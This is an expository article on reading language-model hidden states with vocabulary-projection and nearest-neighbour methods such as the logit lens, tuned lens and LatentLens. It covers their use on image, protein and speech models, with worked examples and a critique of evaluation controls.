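# Reading the hidden states of language models beyond images: nearest-neighbour and vocabulary-projection methods in other modalities and architectures

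## Hidden states and the main ways of putting words to them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. After each of its layers, the network represents each piece of the input only as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. These vectors are its hidden states. Interpretability research, which studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do, has produced several methods for attaching words to a hidden state. A person can use them on a vector from the middle of the network and get back a word such as "dog" or "tower", or sometimes just a comma.

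Much of the interest comes from AI safety. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field to assess whether knowing how models work makes them safer, and they devote a chapter to methods for explaining hidden states. These methods were first developed for text. Researchers now also use them on models that take in images or sound, where the results depend a good deal on the method. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) read the same image inputs in three ways and got very different estimates of how interpretable the inputs were. They suggest trying their own method on speech, on soft prompts (input vectors learned in training rather than derived from text) and on reasoning steps that a model carries out in vectors instead of words.

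### From tokens to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can take in or put out, which has about 50,000 entries in some models and over 250,000 in others.

The first step is a lookup. The embedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the row for the token at a given position becomes the hidden state at that position before the first layer. (Older models add a second vector that marks the position. Newer ones, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), bring position in later, inside the attention blocks.) Each layer then computes an update and adds it:

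hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the hidden state that enters layer l, and Fₗ(hₗ) is the update the layer adds to it. The update comes from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions (omitted from the formula for brevity), followed by a feed-forward block, which transforms each position on its own.

Because each layer only adds to the hidden state, the state at any depth is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the layers so far have added at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel between layers. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

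After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state, which brings its numbers to a standard scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This matrix holds one vector uᵥ for each vocabulary token v, so the product is one score, or logit, per token:

logit(v) = Norm(h) · uᵥ

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. These probabilities are the model's prediction of the next token.

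The state at one position has to become a prediction of the token at the next position, so somewhere in the layers a vector that began by representing the current token comes to represent what follows it. The unembedding matrix also does not simply reverse the embedding matrix. Elhage and colleagues show this with a model that has no layers. It embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so the best it can do is reproduce how often each token follows each other token. For example, it predicts "Obama" after "Barack".

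### Score, keep the best, return the labels

Krojer and colleagues describe the simpler reading methods as instances of one scheme, which starts from a set of labelled reference vectors.

1. Compute a score for the hidden state against every reference vector.
2. Keep the k reference vectors with the highest scores.
3. Return their labels.

Methods of this kind differ only in where the reference vectors come from and in how they compute the score.

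The logit lens uses the unembedding vectors and the inner product:

score(v) = Norm(hₗ) · uᵥ

A vocabulary projection is any method that reads a hidden state as a ranking of the model's own output tokens. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to the hidden state of an earlier layer. It dates from 2020 and was first used on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) shows that the logit lens leaves out the updates from later layers. The model computes its final logits from hₗ, the hidden state after layer l, plus all of those updates, and setting the updates to zero gives the logit lens. A reading after layer 10 is therefore the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

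EmbeddingLens goes to the other end of the network. Its reference vectors are the rows eᵥ of the embedding matrix, and its score is the cosine similarity:

score(v) = (hₗ · eᵥ) / (|hₗ| |eᵥ|)

Because the dot product is divided by the lengths of both vectors, the cosine depends only on their directions. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. Comparing vectors this way is a natural choice for models that take inputs other than text. For example, the component that feeds images into a language model has to produce vectors that can stand in for token embeddings, and the method finds which embeddings those vectors resemble.

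Krojer and colleagues point out two limits of using a model's input or output vectors as the reference vectors. The labels can only be tokens, many of which are fragments of words. Also, states from layer 3 and layer 30 are compared with the same vectors, although there is no particular reason why either should resemble them. Their own method, LatentLens, uses stored hidden states of words in sentences as its reference vectors.

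### A worked example

This example uses a model with two-dimensional hidden states and a vocabulary of three words, and omits normalisation. The hidden state is h = (2, 1). Each word has a single vector that serves as both its embedding and its unembedding, so any disagreement between the methods comes only from how they score the words.

| Word | Reference vector | Inner product with h | Softmax probability | Cosine with h |
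|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| the | (3, −1) | 5 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| run | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.002 | −0.32 |

Vocabulary projection returns "the" with a probability of 0.92, while nearest-neighbour reading returns "dog" with a perfect score, because h is exactly twice the "dog" vector.

The inner product and the cosine disagree because the vector for "the" is almost three times as long as the vector for "dog", and a longer vector gets a larger inner product for the same angle. Halving the vector for "the" to (1.5, −0.5) makes the two words tie with inner products of 2.5 and leaves the cosines unchanged.

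Both answers are valid. If the network stopped at this point, it would output "the", and the state points in the direction of "dog". The projection is the method for finding out what the model is about to produce, but the nearest neighbour is probably the better guide to what an image patch contains. In real models, the reference vectors also differ between the methods, which makes it much harder to tell why two readings disagree.

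### The tuned lens

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, where its readings approach the final prediction more or less steadily from layer to layer. It does much worse on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M, where Belrose and colleagues found that it fails to extract plausible predictions. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half of the layers is often the input token.

Readings that look sensible can still be biased. Belrose and colleagues call a lens biased if, averaged over a large body of text, it gives some tokens more probability than the model's final output does. They measured this bias with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 or 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the output of Pythia 160M differs from that of the much larger Pythia 12B by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. With a bias this large, a common word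 at the top of an early layer's reading may have nothing to do with the input.

They trace the trouble to two sources. The later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, and the logit lens throws this average away along with everything else. Hidden states also drift: the directions in which they vary most change from layer to layer, often sharply just before the output. The tuned lens corrects for both with an affine map, which is a matrix and an added vector, for each layer:

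score(v) = Norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ) · uᵥ

The vector bₗ replaces the missing average, and the matrix Aₗ translates the coordinates of layer l into those of the last layer. The model stays frozen during training. Aₗ starts as the identity, so the map initially changes nothing, and training then adjusts the map to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's own final distribution. Training does not use the true next tokens, so it does not reward the lens for information that the model lacks.

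The tuned lens does improve on the logit lens, and the gain is largest before the final layers. *Darkness Visible* (2026) measured how often each lens's top reading was the correct next token in a twelve-layer model. The logit lens scored 3.0% after the first layer and 10.8% after the seventh, compared with 9.0% and 19.0% for the tuned lens. After the last layer both score 39.0%, as they must. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a bigger gain in the middle layers, from an accuracy of 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36. It attributes the logit lens's failure to the residual stream having no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it, without changing what the model does. This explanation seems inadequate, because the freedom to choose coordinates does not explain why they change between layers. Such a rotation would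 also turn the unembedding matrix, so the logit lens would give the same readings as before (normalisation aside).

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so a good score shows that the coming prediction can already be recovered from the state. The lens is not trained to bring out anything else the state holds.

### Probes, autoencoders and newer variants

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a chosen property, such as whether a noun is plural, from hidden states. Krojer and colleagues remark that the logit lens and EmbeddingLens are closely related to linear probes. Both also apply a linear map, but the map is already part of the model.

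A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to express a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. According to Zhang and colleagues, the set typically has 16 to 128 times as many directions as the state has dimensions, and each direction still needs a label, which researchers can get by projecting the direction onto the vocabulary.

Newer methods include the Jacobian lens, which maps a hidden state to the final layer using the model's average derivative, and language models trained to describe hidden states in sentences.

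### What a reading can show

If one of these methods returns "dog", the result may support the claim that the word can be read from the state, that the state encodes the word's meaning, or that the model uses this information. Each claim needs different evidence.

Readability is the weakest, and even it takes some care to establish. The three-step scheme returns k labels even for a vector of random numbers, because some of the 50,000 reference vectors must score highest. So a reading is informative only if it matches an independent standard more often than chance. For text, this standard is easy to find because the next token is known.

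A word can pass that test and still fail to describe the content of the state. Krojer and colleagues give an example from an image containing printed words. At a patch where LatentLens returned "couch", the logit lens returned "potato", which is a good continuation but not what the patch shows. Conversely, *PatchLens* (2026) notes that information that later layers depend on may never appear among the top-ranked tokens, so a missing word does not prove that the content is missing.

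Reading a hidden state cannot establish whether the model uses the information found there. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may have dropped out of the top ranks by layer 20. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, call the evidence from vocabulary projection correlational. Zhang and colleagues also grade it as correlational, and they rate the causal strength of probing as "weak". Establishing whether the model uses the information requires a causal test, in which researchers edit a hidden state and check whether the output changes as expected from the reading.

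The usual procedure, as Rai and colleagues describe it, uses two prompts, such as one asking for the capital of France (answer "Paris") and one asking for the capital of Italy (answer "Rome"). The experimenter runs the French prompt again but replaces one internal vector with its counterpart from the Italian run. If the model no longer favours "Paris", that vector was necessary for the answer. In the reverse experiment, the experimenter puts the French vector into the Italian run. If the model then favours "Paris", the vector was sufficient for that answer, at least in part. Setting a vector to zero instead can put the model in a state that never arose in training, so a changed answer may only mean that the edit broke something. Swapping in a vector from another real input mostly avoids this problem.

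Belrose and colleagues ran such a test on the tuned lens. They identified the directions in the residual stream that most influence the lens's readings, removed them from the hidden states, and found that these directions also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. They also propose a stricter standard, under which an edit that doubles the lens's probability for "dog" should change the model's output in a similar way. Much work does not go this far, and some of it is explicit about that. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which examines how language models choose between scripts, limits its logit-lens readings to the last ten layers and treats them as a sign of what is decodable. Krojer and colleagues list as a limitation that they have not studied how their readings relate to the model's behaviour.

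### Outside text

All of this was worked out on models that take in words and put out words, and much of it quietly depends on that.

An input vector may not correspond to any word in the vocabulary. In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder turns each patch of the picture into a vector, and a small projection places that vector among the token embeddings in the input sequence. Someone then has to judge whether a label such as "tower" fits the patch. Soft prompts are harder to label because there is no picture to check the label against.

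A model's outputs may not be words. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies the logit lens and the tuned lens to protein models, after training new affine maps on protein sequences. The formulas are unchanged, but they produce a ranking of amino acids, which a biologist still has to interpret. For a robot controller that outputs movements, the readings are even less like words.

The state of interest may also lie outside the residual stream. State-space models, for example, keep a separate memory that each layer updates from one position to the next. The unembedding matrix never acts on this memory directly. The memory may also have a different number of dimensions from the residual stream, in which case its inner product with an unembedding vector is undefined.

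## Images: comparing visual tokens with words in context

In many vision-language models, a small projector connects a vision encoder and a language model that developers trained separately. The projector may be a single matrix or a shallow network, and it maps the encoder's vector vᵢ for each image patch into the space of the token embeddings:

pᵢ = proj(vᵢ)

Researchers call the resulting vectors visual tokens. These tokens usually come before the text in the input sequence, and the language model processes them like any other input. Each position can draw only on earlier ones, so visual tokens receive no information from a question that follows them. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that they therefore encode only what is available from the image.

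The simplest training recipe freezes the encoder and the language model and trains only the projector, so that the correct caption becomes more probable given an image and an instruction. This objective does not require visual tokens to resemble words, and it excludes the model's outputs at image positions. Models trained this way still write reasonable captions, and it is not obvious why such a small connector is enough.

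The projector may place each image patch near words that describe it. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, found that visual tokens in the LLaVA model become easier to interpret in the vocabulary from layer to layer. The language model may be gradually turning image content into words, or vocabulary projection may work better near the output. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, use the input embeddings as reference vectors because an output projection cannot show whether the projector supplied the content or the language model added it later.

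### How LatentLens works

LatentLens takes its reference vectors from the same language model that processes the image. Krojer and colleagues build and search this collection of vectors in four steps.

1. Run a large collection of phrases through the language model. They used 2.99 million from Visual Genome, a dataset of written descriptions of image regions.
2. Store the hidden state of each token at eight layers (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two near the end), together with its phrase. To save memory, keep a random sample of at most 20 occurrences of each vocabulary token.
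3. Take the hidden state of a visual token from any layer and compute its cosine similarity with every stored state, including those from other layers.
4. Return the phrases with the highest similarities and mark the matching word in each.

A word's stored state depends on the words before it but not on those after it. The state for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" can differ from the state for "clocks" in a phrase about a shop window, so a patch showing a church tower can match the first more closely. Because LatentLens has the whole phrase available, it can also join fragments such as "b", "elf" and "ry" into "belfry", which the logit lens and EmbeddingLens cannot do.

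To find out whether the phrases help, Krojer and colleagues looked at 50 readings already judged interpretable. The preceding words improved the description in 64% of them, made no difference in 28% and were misleading in 8%.

Encoding the phrases takes about two hours of GPU time for each language model, and building the full index takes about 13 hours. The index occupies about 26 GB. A search then takes about 29 ms per image. (The paper gives a count of about 2.5 million stored states per layer, which cannot be right if each of 26,862 tokens has at most 20. The maximum would be about 537,000.)

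### Nine controlled models and six existing ones

In the main experiment, Krojer and colleagues combined three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with three vision encoders. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images paired with text, and DINOv2 on images alone. For each of the nine pairs, they trained a three-layer projector on detailed captions and kept everything else frozen. They then took 100 patches from 100 images and read each patch at nine layers with LatentLens, EmbeddingLens and the logit lens.

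GPT-5 judged the results using the image with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours, a close-up of the box, and the five highest-ranked words. A word could be concrete (visible in the box), abstract (related to the content of the box) or global (visible elsewhere in the image). A visual token counted as interpretable if at least one of the five words fell into any of these categories. The input did not include the LatentLens phrases, because whole sentences had made GPT-5's verdicts less consistent.

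The authors also labelled 1,020 readings by hand, and the judge agreed with the majority human verdict on 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Averaged over the nine controlled models and six existing ones, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with the logit lens. In the controlled models, LatentLens mostly stayed between 60% and 85% at every layer. EmbeddingLens depended heavily on the language model, reaching 34–62% with OLMo but less than 20% with Qwen2. The logit lens stayed below 25% in the early layers of all nine.

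Near the output, the logit lens is at least competitive with LatentLens. It reached 60–80% at layers 24 and 30 of the OLMo models, while LatentLens dropped to around 53% at the final layer of some of them. The logit lens can also be good enough for relative comparisons. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) acknowledges that it underestimates early layers but still uses it to measure how far the readings of two entities differ, since a bias that affects both entities matters less.

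Results varied more across the six existing models. LatentLens averaged 86% on Molmo-7B-D and 78% on Molmo-72B, but only 33–35% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Size alone cannot explain the two low scores, because the largest of these four models, Molmo-72B, scored well. EmbeddingLens reached 70% on Molmo-72B, so using words in context added only about 8 points on that model.

Krojer and colleagues also tested whether the logit lens fails only because it does not translate between layers. They trained a tuned lens on about 1.15 million visual tokens for each of four model pairs. The table shows the average percentage of visual tokens that were interpretable and a separate GPT-4o rating, from 1 to 10, of the model's captions.

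| Model pair | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens | Caption rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B + SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 | 6.95 |
| LLaMA3-8B + DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 | 4.46 |
| Qwen2-7B + SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 | 6.77 |
| OLMo-7B + CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 | 6.60 |

The tuned lens gave worse results in three of the four models. For OLMo with CLIP, it helped in early layers but scored 31–44 percentage points lower in late ones. This is probably because the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output at the same position, and nothing in these models' training made that output describe the patch at an image position. The logit lens showed the same problem on a small scale when it returned "potato" at the printed word "couch".

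### Why early visual tokens match the middle layers

LatentLens can show which layer of text a visual token most resembles. A visual token at the input usually matches text from layer 8 or 16, not from the first layers as one would expect. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. In OLMo-7B with SigLIP, most neighbours of the input visual tokens come from layer 8, and from about that depth onwards visual tokens match text from their own layer. In Qwen2-7B with SigLIP, the best matches come from layer 16, whatever the visual token's own layer. Krojer and colleagues also found the leap in all six existing models.

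Their explanation is that visual tokens have already been through a network. A word's embedding comes from a lookup table and contains no information about the sentence it appears in, so the language model needs several layers to work out what the word means there. The vision encoder has done comparable work on a patch before the language model receives it.

Measurements of how much hidden states change seem to support this. The cosine similarity between a text token's hidden state and its input embedding often falls below 0.4 by layer 4. For visual tokens, it often stays above 0.8 up to the middle layers, which may mean they need less further processing by the language model.

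However, part of this difference may come from the lengths of the vectors. Visual token vectors are often 10 to 100 times as long as text token vectors in these models. Each block normalises its input before computing an update, so a longer hidden state does not produce a larger update. Suppose a layer adds a perpendicular update of length 2 to a text state of length 1 and to a visual state of length 100. The cosine similarity between the states before and after the update is 0.45 for the text state and 0.9998 for the visual state. A visual token could therefore keep its direction because its vector is long, even if the layers add as much to it as to a word. Vector length does not explain why the direction matches middle layers, but it makes slow change weaker evidence for the explanation.

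Fan and colleagues provide better support. They report that the informative visual tokens align with intermediate layers rather than with the initial embeddings, and that feeding these tokens directly into the middle of the network is sufficient. If the early layers did essential work on visual tokens, skipping those layers should hurt performance.

The match varies in strength. In Qwen2-VL, whose developers also trained the language model on images, input visual tokens match text from layer 4. Their similarity to their own input falls from 0.96 to 0.10 by the final layer. A language model trained on images evidently processes them more than a frozen one does.

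### What can go wrong with cosine similarity

Hidden states may share a large common component, which raises the cosine similarity even of otherwise unrelated states. A similarity of 0.3 may therefore be less notable than a comparison with random vectors suggests. Two independent random vectors with 4,096 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and their cosine has a typical size of about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

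A single dimension can be enough to give two vectors a high cosine similarity. Suppose two vectors have 1,000 dimensions, the same coordinate is 50 in both, and all the others are randomly +1 or −1. Their inner product is about 2,500 and each has a squared length of about 3,500, so their cosine is about 0.71 although 999 of the 1,000 coordinates are unrelated. Researchers call such coordinates rogue dimensions. If visual tokens and text from layer 8 shared one, the match with the middle layers could be an artefact.

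Krojer and colleagues looked for rogue dimensions by plotting all the coordinate values of the longest visual token in each controlled model. They report no systematic evidence of them. The values followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution in every model, so the great length of these vectors, which exceeds 100,000 in some models, comes from larger values in all dimensions rather than from a few extreme ones. Cosine similarity divides out a uniform increase in length, so such an increase should not affect the ranking.

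This makes the simplest artefact unlikely, but a histogram of one vector per model is a limited check. Many visual tokens could still share a common direction, even if all their coordinates had moderate values. Subtracting each layer's average hidden state before computing similarities would test this more directly.

LatentLens also returns nearest neighbours for every visual token, however low their similarity. At layer 16, the distribution of similarity to the nearest neighbour has two peaks in several models, one around 0.15–0.2 and one around 0.35–0.4. The visual tokens in the lower peak may well have no good match among the stored words. For text embeddings, *Process then Retrieve* (2026) sets a threshold at the point where the nearest neighbours of a word such as "ocean" degrade into noise. Such a threshold for visual tokens would let LatentLens report that it found no label.

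### How much of the 68% is chance

The judging rule is generous. If each returned word had an independent probability q of fitting the image, the probability that at least one of five fits would be

1 − (1 − q)⁵

This is 0.23 for q = 0.05, 0.41 for q = 0.1 and 0.67 for q = 0.2, so a method whose individual words fit only a fifth of the time would score about as well as LatentLens. Real neighbours are often near-synonyms, which makes the effect smaller, but the category "abstract" makes it larger, because the judge could accept "anything deemed semantically related to the region or the whole image context". The most common abstract words were "foreground", "background" and "backdrop", which could apply to almost any photograph.

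The choice of phrases adds to the problem because Visual Genome consists of descriptions of images, so nearly everything LatentLens can return is a word that might fit a picture. The other two methods use model vocabularies, which also contain code, word fragments and words in other scripts. LatentLens therefore differs from EmbeddingLens both in using hidden states from sentences and in drawing on a more visual list of words. Restricting EmbeddingLens to whole words from Visual Genome would separate the effects of these two differences, but Krojer and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They accept that the corpus may influence their judgments and have since released a more general set of stored states.

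They also do not report the two controls that would measure chance most directly: looking up random vectors with the same statistics as visual tokens, and showing the judge words retrieved for a different image. The second is easy to run and would be especially useful, because it would keep the same words and judge and remove only the link between the words and the image.

Two of their other experiments give a rough idea of the floor. After 100 of 12,000 training steps, when the projector had learned very little, 11.7% of visual tokens counted as interpretable. In the other experiment, they trained a projector to answer only whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image. Interpretability fell by 34 percentage points, from a baseline of 72% to about 38%, and the accepted words were a few generic ones such as "upper", "background" and "outside". "Upper" may be correct information for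 that task, so 38% is not a pure chance rate, but it does show that a model can score fairly well with labels that give little information about what is in the picture.

The effect of corpus size supports the same conclusion. Krojer and colleagues kept random subsets of the stored states for three model pairs. LatentLens scored 58% with 0.1% of the states, 67% with 1%, and 72% with either 10% or all of them. An index of about 250 MB is almost as useful as the full one. But a score of 58% with so few reference vectors suggests that a loosely related word is often enough, and they note that a smaller corpus mostly reduces precision.

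The labels also vary between training runs. With a different random seed, the percentage of interpretable tokens hardly changed, but only 2.5 of the top five tokens were the same on average. Replacing the three-layer projector with a single matrix left the percentage within 0.2 points of the baseline, with 2.1 tokens in common. So the match between the two networks does not require a complicated projector, but a patch's label depends partly on the training run.

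There is still good reason to think the readings contain real information about the image. Concrete words are by far the largest category, at about 65%. The printed words are stronger evidence, because at several patches containing text the nearest stored state belonged to exactly the printed word, which is very unlikely to happen by chance with more than 26,000 tokens to choose from. The 68% is best taken as a generous upper estimate for useful labels. The advantage over the other methods is more certain than that figure, though some of that advantage probably also comes from the corpus.

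### A second lens on the same models

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, reran LatentLens on four models and compared it with a method that works from the output side. Krojer also worked on the LatentLens paper, so this is not an independent replication.

An attention block contains many heads, each of which copies information from earlier positions through its own fixed matrix. Feucht and colleagues first looked for the heads that help models read printed text. They placed random English words on photographs, asked the models to transcribe them, and used the logit lens to find the heads whose outputs most favoured the right word. When they replaced the output of each head in the top 10% with its average, the models could no longer transcribe the words. Doing the same to an equal number of random late-layer heads did less damage.

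These heads turned out to work on more than text. When the researchers redirected them to a patch showing a bird's wing, the model produced "feathers". They then added up the matrices of the top heads to obtain one matrix L, and read hidden states with

score(v) = Norm(L h) · uᵥ

This is the logit lens with one extra step, which picks out the part of the hidden state that the heads would pass on. L consists of weights the model already has, so it requires no training, unlike the map in a tuned lens.

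The new lens returned sensible words at the input layer, where the ordinary logit lens returns mostly noise. With GPT-5 judging 100 patches at six layers, it scored 40.5 percentage points higher than LatentLens on LLaVA-NeXT-34B, one of the two models on which LatentLens had done badly, and about the same on the other three models. The visual tokens of LLaVA-NeXT-34B evidently contained readable content that LatentLens missed. The result also weakens the argument that hidden states of words in sentences are the natural standard of comparison, since a projection onto the output vocabulary can work at every layer if it first selects the right part of the state.

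In the rerun, a few of the nearest neighbours were blank spaces with high cosine similarity, mainly in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B. Feucht and colleagues therefore retrieved 32 neighbours and kept the first five that were actual words.

Their paper also includes a kind of control that the original study lacked. For each object category in a standard image collection, they compared the highest probability the lens gave to the object's name in images with and without the object. The lens separated the two groups almost perfectly at all layers. It was much worse at locating the object within the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it scored 0.190 on a measure of overlap that is 1 when the highlighted and true regions coincide, compared with 0.161 for the logit lens and 0.167 for randomly chosen heads. Some of the information about an object may be at patches elsewhere in the image.

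### Whether the model uses what LatentLens finds

More interpretable visual tokens evidently do not make a model better at describing images. In the table above, LLaMA3 with DINOv2 has the highest LatentLens score of the four models but the worst caption rating, 4.46, while LLaMA3 with SigLIP has the lowest LatentLens score and the best caption rating.

Krojer and colleagues tried setting 30% of the visual tokens to zero, choosing either the more or the less interpretable ones, to see which mattered more for captions. Some language models behaved strangely, and the researchers left the results out because they considered them too preliminary.

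Removing visual tokens can show where the model gets its information. Neo and colleagues removed the tokens belonging to an object in LLaVA, and accuracy at identifying the object fell by more than 70%. Fan and colleagues sorted visual tokens into three groups and found that only about 60% of them carry meaningful information, while the rest can be removed without hurting performance. LatentLens scores above 60% on many models, so it may well be labelling some tokens that the model does not need, although the two studies used different models. Deleting a token removes everything in it, so the result cannot show whether the model used the particular content its label describes.

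A more specific test edits one concept and leaves the rest of the hidden state alone. Feucht and colleagues did this with their own lens in two Qwen3-VL models. They used an approximate inverse of L to compute a vector for each of two words, an old concept and a new one. They then measured how strongly the old vector was present in a hidden state h:

λ = (h · v_old) / |v_old|²

and replaced it with a scaled amount of the new one:

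h′ = h − λ v_old + α λ v_new

If the old concept is absent from a patch, λ is close to zero and the edit does almost nothing. The researchers applied the edit at every layer and image position, then asked the model to describe the image. After they replaced "ant" with "iPod", Qwen3-VL-2B described an iPod on a green plant stem, with a glossy reddish-brown finish. After they replaced "tractor" with "revolver", Qwen3-VL-8B described a surreal revolver modified to look like a full-sized classic car, apparently because the wheels and driver were still in the image. On 256 test images, these edits worked better than edits that used the unembedding vectors directly.

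The appearance of the new word is not very surprising, because L is constructed to turn v_new into approximately the output vector for that word. Any selected head that attends to the patch will therefore push the model towards saying it. The new object also took on the colour and surroundings of the old one, which is better evidence that the edit changed the content of the image representation. The edits needed α greater than 1, and the published examples use 4 or 5, so they add the new concept several times as strongly as the old one was present.

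None of these edits used directions from LatentLens. A comparable test would move a visual token from one group of stored states towards another, for example from "clocks" to "windows", and check whether the caption changes accordingly. A random move of the same length would serve as a control.

### Models trained on images and text from the start

All of the models above started from a language model already trained on text. Some newer systems instead train one network on text and images together and can generate both. Krojer and colleagues propose extending LatentLens to these systems, but no one seems to have published a test yet.

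Matching visual tokens to words in context may be difficult in models trained from scratch on both images and text. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) examined two such models, Chameleon and Emu3. Using 10,000 images with captions, they measured the cosine similarity between image and text states at each layer. In Chameleon, the median stayed below 0.10 throughout. In Emu3, it started at about 0.2 and fell to zero. In LLaVA, which was built from a language model, it rose from 0.2 to 0.5. When they clustered the hidden states, every cluster in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only image states or only text states.

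Nearest-neighbour reading can work even when average similarity is low, because it needs only the right words to be closer than the wrong ones. In the early stages of the LatentLens project, Krojer and colleagues found many meaningful words with EmbeddingLens at similarities of only 0.07–0.15. The bigger problem may be that information about the image collects outside the patches. In both models, Serra and colleagues found that a special token marking the end of the image receives a large share of the attention that text positions give to the image, at times 40–50% in Chameleon. They also measured what share of a state's 30 nearest neighbours came from images of the same class. In Chameleon, this share rose above 0.4 for the end-of-image token, while the patches gradually lost class information after layer 10.

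In causal tests, blocking the text from attending to the end-of-image token sharply reduced performance on image classification, question answering and captioning. Replacing that token's hidden state with one from another image changed the text the model generated about the picture. In LLaVA and similar models, the information instead reached the text through many patches. So anyone applying LatentLens to Chameleon should include the end-of-image token. Reading only the patches could give the impression that the model has no interpretable image content, when most of it has moved to one position.

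Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, went in the other direction and turned text states into pictures, using six models that can generate images. They put the hidden state of a word in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing" and had the model generate the image. Before inserting the state, they subtracted the average state of its layer and rescaled each coordinate, which reduces the influence of shared components and dominant dimensions. On test questions, this recovered the unnamed object 33% of the time in three models, compared with 25% when they inserted the state unchanged.

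For the question "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?", the state at "animal" produced a picture of an elephant, although the word "elephant" appears in neither the question nor the answer. In five models, the method recovered such intermediate concepts in at least two thirds of the questions the model answered correctly. The logit lens, tuned lens and Jacobian lens placed the concept among their top ten words in at most four questions per model.

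Braun and colleagues also estimated chance performance by randomly swapping the correct and alternative labels 10,000 times. For words with two meanings, such as "seal", the pictures showed the right meaning for both uses in 63–75% of cases, compared with 31–38% by chance. On a harder test with pairs of described objects, one model succeeded in 2 of 30 cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. They did not test Chameleon or Emu3, so it remains unclear whether those models' separate text and image states can be read this way.

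### Earlier work and proposed extensions

The idea of searching a collection of words in context is older than LatentLens. Krojer and colleagues credit Eyal and colleagues (2022), whose *Large Scale Substitution-based Word Sense Induction* used a large index of contextual word embeddings linked to their sentences. Phukan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Logit Lens*, used contextual embeddings in vision-language models to reduce hallucinations (claims about things that are not in the image). Their method used the average embedding of the answer the model had just generated and did not search a large collection of outside text. LatentLens adds the use of such a collection to label visual tokens throughout the network.

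One proposed improvement is to write new phrases for each visual token instead of relying on a fixed corpus. In a small trial, Krojer and colleagues had GPT-4o vary the words before the matched word over six rounds and kept the variants with the highest cosine similarity. This raised the similarity for 17 of 20 visual tokens, by 0.017 on average. For example, "a white and black peaked building with a peaked roof" became "grand arched beige building", and the similarity rose from 0.415 to 0.463. In seven cases a different word became the best match, so the ranking partly depends on which sentences are in the corpus. The search optimises the same cosine similarity that it reports, so a separate check is still needed to tell whether the new phrases describe the patches better.

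They also suggest using LatentLens to detect hallucinations and testing whether interpretable visual tokens matter more for a model's answers than the others do. They suggest applying it to video, soft prompts, latent reasoning steps and speech as well.

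## Speech: whether audio is turned into text inside the model

Language models take in speech in two main ways. Some, such as Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, are laid out like the vision-language models above, but with an encoder for audio instead of images, and they answer in text. Others first turn the sound into tokens called speech units. A separate network computes a feature vector for each short stretch of audio, and a clustering step replaces each vector with the number of the nearest of, for example, 500 standard vectors. These units join the text tokens in the vocabulary, so a single network can both take in speech and produce it.

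The difference affects what a vocabulary projection can show. Ultravox outputs only text, so the logit lens returns text tokens at every audio position, whether or not the model has recognised any words. In a model that also has speech units in its vocabulary, the lens can return text or speech tokens. Such a model mostly has to predict more speech at audio positions, so text tokens in its middle layers would be more surprising.

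Either kind of model might first turn speech into text internally. It would then work much like older systems, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the audio and passes the text to a language model. A transcript leaves out tone of voice, and preserving tone is a main reason for giving models audio directly.

### One word, many positions

A common written word usually takes up one position in the input, but a spoken word takes up several, and no single position is certain to encode it. At the first position, the model cannot yet determine how the word will end, and by the last, it may already be processing the next word.

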